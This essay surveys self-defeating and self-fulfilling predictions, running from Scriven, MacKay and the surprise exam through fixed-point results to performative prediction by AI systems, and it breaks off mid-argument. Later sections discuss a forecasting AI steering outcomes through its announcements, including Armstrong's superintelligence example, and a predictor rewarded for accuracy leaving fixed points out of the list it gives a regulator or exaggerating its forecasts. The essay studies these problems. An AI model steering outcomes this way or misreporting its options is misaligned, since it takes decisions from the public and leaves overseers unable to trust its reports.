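If the machine announces a probability p below 50%, its error is 1 − p, which is more than one half; otherwise its error is p, which is at least one half. Its error is therefore smallest when it announces 50%, a forecast that someone who knew nothing about Bob might also have made.

The example depends on Bob's sudden change at 50%. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven suggests that a contrary person can refute statistical forecasts as easily as individual ones. If the person hears that he will choose from the first half of a list of options r% of the time, he can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time. But if r is 50, following this rule makes the forecast true. When a hearer reacts gradually, there is always some figure that stays accurate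 once announced, but there is none for Bob because he jumps from certainly acting to certainly refraining.

Hearers can produce a jump like this without wanting to prove anybody wrong. Scriven gives the example of an election in which some of a candidate's supporters desert him as soon as a forecast shows him winning. Suppose that he would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that supporters amounting to 10% of all voters would switch to his rival on hearing that he was ahead. He would then get 45% if a pollster announced any figure above 50%, and 55% if she announced 50% or less, so any figure she published would be wrong. If only 3% would switch, she could announce 52% and be exactly right.

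### Whether a competent hearer would rebel

One could object that Bob is irrational. The philosopher James Joyce holds that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should" or "I am unlikely to do this, so I should". Askell replies that Bob may enjoy acting against predictions, in which case it makes sense for him to take them into account.

Scriven calls a chooser *contrapredictive* if the value she places on doing something unpredicted is greater than the difference in value between her best and worst options. Suppose a diner values the fish at 10 and the pasta at 7, and values ordering something other than what her companion has told her she'll order at another 4. If he predicts fish, she orders the pasta, which is now worth 11 to her, against 10 for the fish. If he predicts pasta, she orders the fish, which is now worth 14, against 7 for the pasta. Any bonus above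 3 would make both predictions false. Scriven thinks such preferences are common in cards, business, love and war.

Scriven also describes an experiment on himself to show that he could refute even an omniscient predictor's announcement. Somebody guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Since there are only two options, each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an omniscient predictor would have announced. After ten refuted guesses, the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024. So he has almost certainly refuted such an announcement at least once, without feeling anything force his head round.

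This makes Rebellion hard to deny when the forecast comes from somebody else, but it doesn't show that he has free will in any deep sense, since the box with two lights can do the same. Scriven grants, however, that one can often predict a compulsive person, or a rational and benevolent one, even after telling them the prediction.

### Whether the hearer has to believe the forecast

The brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that a forecast of a person's own choice has a different standing for her than for others, even if she has no wish to defy it. The Grice Club (2011) summarises his thought experiment, in which a scientist uses a complete description of a woman's brain mechanism to calculate what she will decide. A bystander who accepts the data must accept the prediction, just as anyone who accepts astronomical data must accept the predicted date of an eclipse. MacKay asks whether the prediction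 also has a claim to the woman's *unconditional assent*, meaning that she would be correct to believe it and mistaken to disbelieve it.

MacKay thinks that a person making a free choice is never obliged to believe a prediction of it. Suppose a scientist describes the person's brain as it is before she hears the description. If she comes to believe it, her brain changes and the description is out of date. The scientist could instead write a description that will be correct if she believes it. She would then be right to believe it, but if she disbelieved it, her brain would be in a different state, the description would be false, and she would not be mistaken in rejecting it.

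The argument works for a complete description of her brain, but it's less convincing for a forecast of what she will do. If you tell a lifelong vegetarian that she won't order the steak, her brain changes slightly, but she doesn't order it whether or not she believes you. If she disbelieved you, she would be wrong. MacKay's conclusion holds only where believing or disbelieving the forecast affects the choice. In those cases, he identifies something that the red and green box doesn't show. A forecast can be true even after the hearer has heard it, and she can still be free to reject it without error, because rejecting it would have made it false.

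### Whether silence protects the predictor

Scriven rejected the usual assumption that the predictor can avoid the whole problem by keeping quiet. He wrote that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not", and he tried to prove that some predictions are unmakable.

Suppose that a contrary chooser has all the information that the predictor has about her, and has the time and equipment to work out what follows from it before she has to choose. If this information implied that she would take a particular option, she would work this out and take a different one. The information would then have implied something false, which is impossible if all of it is true. Scriven concludes that the information can't imply any particular choice. The predictor therefore has no forecast to reveal or conceal.

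Lewis and Richardson found a hidden premise in this proof. Both sides need to finish their calculations, but how much calculation each requires depends on how much the other does. Suppose that the predictor needs at least one more step than the chooser performs, because it has to trace everything she does, and that she needs at least one more step than the predictor performs in order to duplicate its work. If the predictor can perform m steps and the chooser n, they can both finish only if

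m ≥ n + 1 and n ≥ m + 1,

and no two numbers satisfy both conditions. If the predictor can perform more steps, it finishes, keeps its forecast secret and is right. If the chooser can, the predictor runs out of steps and has to guess.

Scriven had therefore shown less than he thought. For any predictor there could be a chooser able to evade it, and for any chooser there could be a predictor able to predict her, but it doesn't follow that there could be a chooser whom no predictor could predict. Scriven might reply by imagining a chooser who can calculate for as long as she likes before choosing. But if the predictor could do so too, neither would ever stop, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept that anyone could calculate endlessly, even in principle.

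Lewis and Richardson seem right about the proof, and their objection also shows why disclosure is so much worse for the predictor than secrecy. If the predictor announces its forecast, the chooser does not need to calculate anything. Lewis and Richardson accept that she will then make the forecast false, however powerful the predictor is.

A predictor can reveal a forecast by acting on it, even without announcing it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent reads a driver's terrible record and turns down his application for collision cover. The driver can tell from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result. Scriven advises a predictor with good secret information about an opponent not to use it until there is a great deal to gain, because using it is likely to reveal it.

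### The book of life

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that someone could read an accurate account of his own future. In a story from his 1968 article *Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life*, the narrator finds a book that describes his whole life and decides to refute it. He reads an entry about what he will be doing a little later and plans to do something else, but then drifts off. In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), he comes to at 3:21 and congratulates himself, because he remembers the entry as being for 3:19. He opens the book to check and finds "He is reading this sentence" under 3:21.

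The book's author could write a true entry even though the narrator would read it and want to prove it wrong. But the entry comes true only because the narrator daydreams and misremembers the time. If he had set an alarm for 3:21 and left the book shut, the entry would have been false.

Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), a supplement to a philosophy textbook, describes Fred Schmidlap, who reads a scientist's book predicting the colour of the socks he will put on and always chooses another colour. However good the scientist is, no book that Fred can consult in advance will be right about his socks. The scientist can predict the colour without difficulty if he keeps the prediction to himself.

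Goldman is right that an accurate book of life is possible for some readers, even unwilling ones. Its author has to anticipate how each entry will affect the reader. He can include the entries that the reader will forget, welcome or be unable to prevent, but he has to leave out the rest, such as the entry about the socks in Fred's case.

### Why knowing everything doesn't help

It is still a puzzle what goes wrong when the Laplacean intelligence types its answer. It knows the laws of nature and the state of the world, and in a deterministic world these settle which light will come on.

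The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers answer by separating two kinds of predictor. An *external* predictor watches the world from outside, and its conclusions are not events in that world. It can foresee what the intelligence will type and how the box will respond, so it predicts the light correctly. An *embedded* predictor is part of the world, and typing its prediction helps cause what happens next. If it types "red", the green light comes on partly because of what it typed. As Dorst observes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, this shows that the paradox arises only if the prediction is a physical event, but one may still want to know what prevents an embedded predictor from having all the right information.

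Ismael argues that determinism doesn't guarantee that a predictor inside the world can foresee what will happen. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events, however long, doesn't by itself determine what happens next, because one can always add another object whose force changes the outcome. To get a definite prediction, one also has to know that the list is complete, and nobody inside the world can learn this by observing one thing after another.

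Relativity makes the gap easier to see. Suppose the box acts at noon and the intelligence has to answer by 11:59. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect the box only if light from it could reach the box by noon. Light from some of these events could not have reached the intelligence by 11:59. For example, a burst of radiation that arrives at 11:59:30 and disturbs the box may come from an event the intelligence could not have detected when it answered.

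This is a good reason to doubt that anyone inside the world could predict everything, but it can't explain why the prediction about the box fails. A well-made box doesn't respond to faint influences from far away, and someone who knows very little physics can predict it when another person does the typing. Ismael's other explanation fits better. Any calculation of which light will come on has to include what the predictor types, so the predictor must predict its own prediction, and doing so gives it a reason to change that prediction. She compares this to asking an oracle a question that neither "yes" nor "no" answers correctly: "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?"

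Dorst objects that explanations based on what the predictor can *know* miss the point, because it could simply guess. Suppose the predictor has listed everything in the world and assumes, without proof, that the list is complete. If the assumption is true and the predictor calculates correctly, its prediction ought to be right, yet the box will make it wrong. Dorst raises the same objection to explanations that appeal to imprecise measurement or to laws too complicated to compute, since a lucky guess could supply whatever was missing.

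He illustrates the problem with two academics, Avi and Trey. Avi has a theory of the laws of nature and of the state of the world at some past time. Trey, who envies her, plans to build a counterpredictive device, use her theory to calculate what it will do, and feed the device the result. If Avi is sure Trey will succeed, she must conclude that her theory is wrong. Changing it won't help, because he will use the new version. It seems bizarre that a rival's plans for next month could show that she is mistaken about the distant past.

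Dorst's solution depends on what laws of nature are. On the view he calls anti-Humean, laws govern what happens and already exist when Avi makes her guess. He compares them to a stone tablet on which God has written the whole of history. You find it in your garden, read that the light will be red, type "red" and see the light turn green. You must have misread the tablet, even if you checked it a hundred times, and nothing explains why you misread it.

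On the rival view, named after David Hume, laws are only a summary of everything that ever happens. That includes Avi's guess and Trey's device, so both help to determine what the laws are. Avi can't be right because the arrangement guarantees that her guess will make the laws different from the ones she guessed.

The explanation is neat, but Dorst accepts that it works only if the future doesn't exist yet, since otherwise the complete summary would already be there to guess. That view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity. He also accepts that philosophers may not need an explanation, because it is a plain contradiction for a predictor's announcement to be right while a working device makes it wrong. But he thinks it would be better to have an explanation, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true.

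There may be a simpler explanation. In a deterministic world, the past state that Avi is guessing about also causes her guess, Trey's plan and the working of his device. Some past states lead to a correct guess, and others lead to Trey feeding a prediction based on her guess into a working device, but none leads to both. When Avi learns that Trey will succeed, she learns something about which kind of past she had. His plans are therefore evidence about the past, just as any effect is evidence about its causes. Dorst could say that this only restates the contradiction, but it removes the impression that a future event causes her guess to be wrong.

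Syrakos (2024) goes further in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*. He argues that the paradox reveals nothing about determinism and shows only that nobody can predict a system while acting on it in a way that makes the prediction false. This narrower conclusion is enough for the question of disclosure.

### What a predictor can still do

The result applies only when a predictor announces which of the available options the hearer will take, the hearer receives the announcement in time to act on it, and he reliably does something else. Every announcement is then false, however much knowledge or computing power the predictor has.

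The predictor may still know what will happen. Rummens and Cuypers imagine one that gives a fixed default answer whenever it can't find an answer that would be true once given. If the default is "red", the predictor and anyone else who knows this can work out that the green light will come on. But if the predictor typed "green", its forecast would be false.

The agent can also tell somebody else, provided the news doesn't reach the person the forecast is about, or seal the forecast until that person has acted. The researchers can truthfully tell Bob that he won't do whatever they give a probability of 50% or more. They can tell the owner of the box that one of the two lights will come on, which is true but not much use to him. Scriven notes that a contrary hearer can prove wrong at most one fewer predictor than he has options. If Fred owns only red socks and blue socks, and one person tells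 him he'll wear the red ones while another tells him he'll wear the blue ones, one of them will be right.

Scriven also concludes that a god could foresee what people will do only by keeping his knowledge from them or by taking away their ability to act against it. His foresight would therefore limit how much he could tell them.

### The surprise examination

An announcement can also cause trouble without changing the event, if it concerns what the hearer will know. The best-known example, first published in 1948, usually involves an examination or a hanging sometime in the following week. A two-day week is enough to show how it works.

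On Friday a teacher tells a student that he will have an exam at noon on Monday or Tuesday, and that he won't know the evening before that it is coming. This amounts to three claims:

- The exam will be on Monday or Tuesday.
- If it is on Monday, he won't know this on Sunday evening.
- If it is on Tuesday, he won't know this on Monday evening.

The student reasons that the exam can't be on Tuesday. If Monday passed without one, he would know on Monday evening that it was coming the next day, and the teacher has said that he won't. The exam would then have to be on Monday, but he would know that on Sunday evening, which she has also ruled out. He concludes that there can't be an exam. When she gives him the exam on Monday, he is astonished, so everything she told him has come true.

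Almost everyone agrees that the student's reasoning is flawed, but they disagree about where the flaw is. The mathematician Timothy Chow points to the student's assumption that, if Monday passed without an exam, he would still know that evening that all three claims were true. He could not know this, because knowing that the exam had to be on Monday or Tuesday would tell him that it was on Tuesday, which would make the last claim false. He would have to wonder whether there was going to be an exam at all, so an exam on Tuesday could surprise him. On this account, the announcement can be true whichever day the exam is held, but the student can't go on knowing that it is true.

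Logicians who define surprise in terms of what the student can *deduce* get different results. On one definition, the exam is a surprise if he can't deduce its date the evening before from the bare claim that it will be on Monday or Tuesday. An exam on Tuesday then can't be a surprise, as he thought. But on Sunday the bare claim leaves both days open, so he can't rule out Monday, and an exam that day makes the announcement true. On another definition, the exam is a surprise only if he can't deduce its date from the whole announcement, including the part about surprise. The announcement then refers to itself, and the logician Frederic Fitch proved that in a two-day week it contradicts itself, so the student was right to think that it couldn't be true.

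Other philosophers reject different steps. Ken Levy argues that a surprise exam can take place on the last day, so the student's reasoning fails at its first step. Charles Chihara blames the assumption that a person who knows something also knows that he knows it.

Chow's account seems the most natural for an ordinary classroom, where a surprise depends on what the student knows and not only on what he could prove. It also explains the one-day version. In Scriven's telling, you tell a friend that you'll give a party for him tomorrow evening and that he won't be able to predict it. He decides that your announcement undermines itself, so there can't be a party, and is then surprised to find one. Your announcement was true, and you and the other guests could know that all along, but he couldn't, because a party he knew about wouldn't have surprised him.

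Unlike Bob, the student can't control the event, and the teacher can hold the exam on whichever day she planned. If she wants to surprise him without saying anything he can't know, she can tell him only that the exam will be on Monday or Tuesday, and then hold it on Monday.

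## Forecasts that come true when they are told, and choosing among them

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that anyone who publishes an economic forecast faces much the same problem as the machine that has to tell Bob what he will do. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he thought that people's response to any forecast with enough authority and reach would invalidate it, and that colleagues who hoped to chart the economy with the new statistics of the 1920s could not succeed.

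Two papers from 1954 gave a more hopeful answer. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may change them. They assumed that a correct private prediction of prices was possible and asked whether a correct public one was too. Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections, where forecasts lead some voters to support the candidate who is ahead (a *bandwagon effect*) and others to support the one who is behind (an *underdog effect*).

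### Why an accurate announcement usually exists

A forecaster who wants to allow for her own influence might start by correcting her forecast repeatedly, each time replacing it with the chance of a jam that would result if she announced it. On the coast road, she would go from 80% to 50%, then to 65%, 57.5% and 61.25%, getting closer each time to the fixed point at 60%.

Correcting the forecast repeatedly doesn't always work. Suppose the reaction function is f(p) = 1 − p. If she starts by announcing 80%, the chance becomes 20%, and if she then announces 20%, it becomes 80%. She can alternate between the two forever without reaching 50%, the accurate forecast. The 1954 argument still holds, because it shows that an accurate forecast exists whether or not repeated corrections lead to it.

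The gap between the probability that results from an announcement and the announced probability is f(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap can't be negative, because f(0) is a probability. At p = 1 it can't be positive, because f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, the gap can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so f(p) = p for at least one p. On the coast road, the gap is 0.9 at p = 0 and −0.6 at p = 1, and it is zero at p = 60%.

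Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the same argument as a drawing exercise. In a square with a diagonal from bottom left to top right, any unbroken line that runs from the left edge to the right edge and stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem leads to the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

The accurate figure may not be very informative. Suppose a thousand people are invited to a party, and each will go only if the announced turnout is below some personal limit. If these limits range evenly from 0% to 100%, announcing 80% attracts 20% of the people and announcing 30% attracts 70%, so f(p) = 1 − p. Each guest switches as suddenly as Bob does, but at a different point, so the crowd responds gradually and an announcement of 50% is accurate. A caterer could plan on that figure, but somebody who knew nothing about the guests might also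 have guessed it, and it would be the same whether 10% or 95% of them would have come without an announcement.

With some audiences, there is only one accurate announcement, or fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a condition that guarantees this. For some fixed number L below 1, changing the announcement by any amount must change the resulting probability by at most L times as much. Two fixed points would violate this condition because the resulting probabilities would be as far apart as the announcements. A continuous reaction function that never rises also has just one fixed point, however steeply it falls, because f(p) − p always decreases as p increases and so can equal zero only once. There can therefore be several fixed points only if forecasts are strongly self-fulfilling, so that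 between any two fixed points, each percentage point added to the announcement adds an average of one percentage point to the chance of the event.

Many self-fulfilling forecasts move people towards the prediction without making it true. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) discusses experiments from 1981 in which Marwell and Ames asked people to contribute to a shared good. A strong version of economic theory predicted that they would contribute nothing. Most groups gave between 40% and 60% of what they had, but graduate students of economics gave only about 20%. Some researchers think that learning the theory makes people more selfish, and others think that selfish people choose to study economics. Even if the theory did change the students, they still gave more than it predicted. Suppose that announcing 0% brings contributions down to 20% and that announcing 50% leaves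 them at 50%. If the response is linear, announcing p leads to contributions of f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true when announced, is then 50%.

### What continuity assumes

For f to be continuous, a small change in the announcement must make only a small change in the result. Bob violates this condition, and so do the deserting voters in Scriven's election.

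The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that election results can't be continuous. With ten voters, a candidate's share can be 40% or 50% but never 43%. In *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, Øfsti and Østerberg (1982) also rejected Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem. They added that newspapers print 43% where the pollster calculated 42.8752%, so readers can't respond to the difference. In a 1998 letter to a newspaper, John Barrow repeated that the theorem doesn't apply to discrete things such as choices. Simon replied to his critics in 1982 and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

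The point about whole votes has a fairly good answer. Suppose that the pollster announces how many of the ten people will vote for the candidate, and that raising her figure by one never changes the result by more than one vote. Then some announcement is right to within one vote, though she may not be able to do better. If six people vote for the candidate when she announces five or fewer, and five do when she announces six or more, then "five" and "six" are each wrong by one. One vote is the difference between a tie and a win in a town with ten voters, but only a thousandth of a percentage point in a city with 100,000. The objection is even weaker against forecasts of probability, because the candidate's chance of winning can take any value between 0 and 1 even if only ten people vote.

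Large jumps are more serious. Retailers charge $39.99 because they believe many customers won't pay $40, and if they are right, sales drop suddenly at that price. A sudden fall, like the one Bob produces, can take f from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, and then no announcement is accurate. But a sudden rise can't remove every fixed point, and it may leave more than one. Suppose that each of two candidates has 46% of the voters and that the other 8% will back whoever the forecast shows ahead. If the pollster announces that the first candidate will get 54%, she will, and the same is true of 46%.

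Aubert and his fellow critics also complained that Simon was trying to establish a fact about society by mathematics alone. They were right that no theorem can show how voters respond to polls. Grunberg and Modigliani thought their conditions normally hold in the real world, but their proof did not support this claim about people. The sociologist Richard Henshel suggested that the theorem might be flawless but apply to nothing. That seems too strong, since Aubert himself pointed out that pollsters already publish forecasts that come true.

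Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

### When allowing for the response works in practice

Even if an accurate announcement exists, the forecaster still has to find it. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) sorts responses to forecasts by whether anyone could predict them and whether the people responding want the forecast to fail.

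He starts with an old example in which an economist's theory correctly predicts wheat prices while nobody else knows about it. Then farmers come to believe the theory, which implies an oversupply and low prices, so they plant less wheat. The price rises and the theory fails. Harel calls this *self-defeating reactivity*. Most earlier definitions depend on what would have happened if nobody had heard the forecast, which nobody can observe. Harel instead compares the theory's predictions before and after people believed them. This is easier to test because an economist can check her old predictions against the data, though she still has to judge whether the farmers' response, and not a drought, caused the later failure.

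Harel calls the farmers' response *weak* because somebody who understands farming could predict it, and the farmers are trying to make money rather than embarrass the economist. A forecaster can allow for this kind of response if it is gradual enough. If it includes sudden changes, she has to examine the particular case, and she may find that no figure would be accurate.

A *strong* response to a prediction is one that nobody could have predicted because it depends on a new invention. Suppose a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer who would otherwise never have thought about asteroids then invents a way to deflect it. Harel concludes that an accurate public prediction is always impossible in such cases, because the forecaster can't write down a reaction function that includes inventions nobody has made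 yet. This is right about a prediction that impact is certain, but the physicist can instead announce a probability below 100%. She can allow for the chance of an invention without knowing what it will be, just as an insurer can allow for accidents, though she will have little evidence for the exact figure.

In *vicious* responses, people set out to make the forecast false. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show her coin first. They didn't think it mattered much in practice, but Harel thinks it might. Suppose a ministry uses its chief economist's forecasts to set the price of wheat. Farmers who want a higher price may grow less than he predicted, accept a loss this year, and point to the shortage as proof that he doesn't understand the market. Harel suggests that this may help explain why shortages often follow price controls. The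 evidence is thin, since anyone who did this would hide it, and low prices can cause shortages even if no one is trying to discredit the forecast. But the farmers have a motive, and a forecaster whose figures determine other people's income should expect some of them to try to make his forecasts fail.

Even when people respond only weakly to a forecast, it can turn out wrong if the forecaster doesn't know enough about them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her. An accurate announcement might exist without anyone ever finding it. He cites a 1964 study by Rothschild of a market in which farmers plan their crops ahead. Prices there swung less and less until they settled, but only when the public forecast was perfect.

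Palacio-Vera's own model distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a road are hermits. If a group has enough hermits, and they revise their expectations after being wrong, behaviour settles at a level that a forecaster can announce without knowing how many people believe her, provided she can make a correct private forecast. This helps the road authority as long as drivers face the same choice often enough to learn from it.

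Depositors who are afraid of a bank run are trackers. In the model, if all of them fully believe the forecaster, she can make a correct public prediction even when a correct private one is impossible. Her credibility is enough to make the prediction come true, so she doesn't need to know anything about the bank.

Harel thinks that self-fulfilling forecasts create no special problem for prediction, because they can only help the forecaster be right. That is true if the forecaster cares only about being right. But when a forecast comes true because people believe it, other forecasts might also have come true if people had believed them. Economists have known for decades that expectations can be self-fulfilling in this way. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces a line from the 1954 papers to John Muth's theory of rational expectations, in which people expect what the economic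 model itself predicts, and then to the "sunspot" models of the 1980s. In those models, an economy can have several self-consistent outcomes, and something as irrelevant as sunspots can determine which one occurs if people expect it to matter.

### A bank with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the forecast plays that part. A newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces probability p, the probability of a run becomes

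f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

At 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the three brackets is zero, so the product is zero, f(p) = p, and the announcement is accurate. No other announcement is accurate, because the product is zero only when one of the brackets is.

| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability once readers have responded |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 58% | 57.5% |
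| 60% | 60.0% |
| 62% | 62.4% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90.0% |

The three differ in what happens after a small mistake. If the newspaper announces a figure slightly above a fixed point, the actual probability exceeds the fixed point by roughly the same error multiplied by the slope of f there. At each fixed point, the slope is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of the two brackets that aren't zero:

- at 10%, 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4
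- at 60%, 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225
- at 90%, 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64

Suppose the newspaper keeps replacing its figure with the probability that its last figure produced. Near 10%, each correction reduces the figure's distance from 10% to about 40% of what it was. Near 90%, each correction reduces the distance from 90% to about 64% of what it was. Near 60%, each correction increases the distance from 60% by about 22.5%. If the newspaper starts at 62%, it will reach 73% after ten corrections and end up near 90%. If it starts at 58%, it will reach 43% after ten corrections and end up near 10%.

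A single announcement of 62% would be only 0.4 percentage points out, so the instability doesn't matter much to a newspaper that publishes once. It does matter if the newspaper updates its figure every morning, or if readers try to work out the true probability for themselves. In those cases, only the forecasts of 10% and 90% are stable under small errors.

The editor therefore has two stable figures to choose from, and a commitment to telling the truth doesn't help her choose between them. If she announces 10% for each of a hundred such banks, about ten will suffer runs, and if she announces 90%, about ninety will, so her forecasts will match the outcomes either way. Her choice of figure influences whether each bank fails. She can't avoid that choice by learning more, because she already knows everything about how her readers will respond.

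Here, foreknowledge gives the editor power over the outcome. In the bank example her power is only partial, because a run could still happen if she published 10% and might not happen if she published 90%. If the fixed points were 0% and 100%, her choice would decide whether the run happened. She can't excuse herself by saying that she only reports what she foresees, because what she foresees depends on what she decides to report. The depositors can reasonably ask her to choose differently, as people can ask a god to change what he has decreed.

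Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a predictor can do well. It can *learn*, by fitting its predictions to the world as it is, or *steer*, by moving the world towards something its predictions fit better. They also compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data that follow a stable prediction never contradict it. An editor who always announced 90% would see a run on nearly every bank and might conclude that banking was dangerous. She could not learn from her records that a forecast of 10% would also have come true.

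### How bad an accurate forecast can be

Most people would prefer the bank to survive, and one of the editor's accurate figures makes that likely. For other predictors, every accurate forecast may lead to a terrible outcome. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a rich donor who has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks you to predict how much he will give. Whatever amount you name, he tears up the cheque and writes another for £1 less than you predicted. The only accurate prediction is £0, because he can't go any lower, and you get nothing.

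If the donor adds £1 instead of subtracting it, the only accurate prediction is the full £2,000,000. The original cheque makes no difference in either case. If the first donor is also a regulator who can fine you, the only accurate prediction is the largest fine he can impose, so there is no limit to how bad a self-confirming forecast can be.

Allowing a prediction to be off by £1 does not settle which amount to predict. If you predict £1,000,000, the first donor gives you £999,999, which is close enough, but every other prediction from £0 to £2,000,000 is just as close. You therefore have to choose among them on some ground other than accuracy. Armstrong adds that one could change the story so that the donor deviates by £2 for most amounts and by £1 only within some narrow range. Allowing a £1 error would then favour that range, however good or bad it was.

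Armstrong accepts that donors like this hardly exist. Real donations come from plans that don't depend much on predictions, and when a forecast does swing an election, the race was usually close anyway. He worries more about forecasts that give people new ideas. Suppose the owner of a company with a yearly profit of $100,000 asks a very capable AI system what next year's profit will be. If it answers "zero", he may conclude that it has foreseen some disaster, close the company and make the answer true. If it answers "ten million", he may look for the only project that could earn that much, cancel everything else and put all his money into it.

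The first answer seems entirely plausible as a self-fulfilling forecast. The second is accurate only if the risky project has good odds once it is funded, in which case the owner may be glad to hear about it. Armstrong's most exotic example is a predicted profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell SUPERINT if they are grouped into numbers and each number is read as a letter of the alphabet (19 is S, 21 is U, and so on). The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligent machine, which then earns exactly that amount. This is far-fetched, but the AI system in the story doesn't need to want to escape or gain power. It only has to search for answers that will be accurate, and this is one of them.

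### Rules for choosing

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that, if an AI system has to consider its own influence at all, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. For the bank, this means announcing 10%. The rule is hard to fault when almost everybody wants the same outcome, but it turns the forecaster into a policymaker when people disagree. In the election where both 54% and 46% are accurate, a pollster who follows the rule has to decide which candidate would govern better and then publish the figure that elects her. His forecast is accurate, but he has still taken the decision away from the voters. Even in the bank's case, some people may think it is badly run and ought to close.

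A forecaster who doesn't want such power could choose the accurate figure closest to what would have happened if she had kept quiet. This limits her influence and spares her from judging whose interests matter more. But it makes her favour whatever was likely to happen anyway. Suppose the bank would have a 70% chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing. The stable figures are 10% and 90%, and 90% is closer, so the editor must announce 90% and make the run more likely, although announcing 10% would have been just as accurate and would probably have prevented it. Depositors who lost their savings could reasonably blame her. The rule also has little effect in Armstrong's example, where the only accurate amount is far from the original cheque. And if readers expect a forecast every morning, its absence will alarm them, so it's unclear what would count as keeping quiet.

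Instead of choosing, the editor could print all the accurate figures and explain that each would be true if she announced it alone. This is the most candid option, but the list is also an announcement, and readers will respond to it. If they treat "10% or 90%" as meaning 50%, the probability of a run becomes 47.6%, and neither figure on the list is right. If they assume the worst, she has in effect announced 90%. In the election, the undecided 8% would learn that either candidate could win, but not which one to follow. Printing the list returns the choice to the public only if people have some way to make it together, which a crowd of frightened depositors lacks.

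The last option is to give the list privately to someone who must answer for the decision, such as a bank regulator. For a bank run this seems the best of the four, because the problem is about power rather than knowledge, and societies already have ways to grant and revoke power over banks. The regulator can ask what the depositors need, choose 10%, and face questions from a legislature afterwards.

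The strongest objection is that she can be accountable only for options she knows about. She relies on the predictor to list them, so a predictor that leaves one figure off has made part of the choice for her. A predictor rewarded for accuracy may have a reason to prefer some fixed points to others. Outsiders also cannot judge her by whether her forecast was accurate, since whichever figure she picks will come true. They need to see the figures she rejected, so somebody has to record the full list before the announcement and publish it once the depositors can no longer react.

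Giving the choice to an official also doesn't make every choice acceptable. No official should choose the next mayor by deciding which of two self-fulfilling forecasts to announce, even if she is willing to answer questions about it later.

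## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will announce

A regulator who has to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts needs a predictor that lists them honestly. She usually can't repeat its calculations, but she can reward it for accuracy. She can pay a human forecaster a bonus based on a score that compares the announcements with what happened, and developers can train an AI system to maximise the same score. However, a predictor can raise its score by changing what happens as well as by improving the announcement.

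### How a score can reward honesty

Suppose a weather forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 60%, and she is paid one dollar times the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she announces a probability p of rain, she expects to earn 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p dollars, so she does best to announce 100%.

The *quadratic score* removes this temptation to exaggerate. It pays 1 − 2(1 − p)² if it rains and 1 − 2p² if it stays dry. An announcement of 60% earns her 0.68 or 0.28, which averages 0.52. An announcement of 100% earns her 1 or −1, which averages only 0.2. If the true probability is q, her expected score is

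1 − 2q(1 − p)² − 2(1 − q)p² = 1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The right-hand side subtracts two penalties from 1. The penalty for error, 2(p − q)², is zero when she announces the true probability. The penalty for unpredictability, 2q(1 − q), is largest when the chance of rain is 50% and zero when rain is certain or impossible. She can't change the weather, so q is fixed and she does best by announcing p = q.

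Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if forecasters get the highest score on average only by announcing the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is strictly proper, and developers use it to train language models to predict text. But a strictly proper score is only guaranteed to reward honesty if the announcement doesn't change the probability of the event.

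### Why exaggeration pays when people are listening

A ticket site predicts whether a concert will sell out, and fans buy sooner if they expect it to. Let the reaction function be

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6),

so that each percentage point added to the announcement adds 0.3 points to the chance of a sell-out. The only fixed point is 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues call an announcement honest if it matches what the predictor believes once it has made that announcement, so 60% is also the only honest figure.

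We can find the figure with the best score by writing p = 0.6 + d, where d is the amount by which the site exaggerates.

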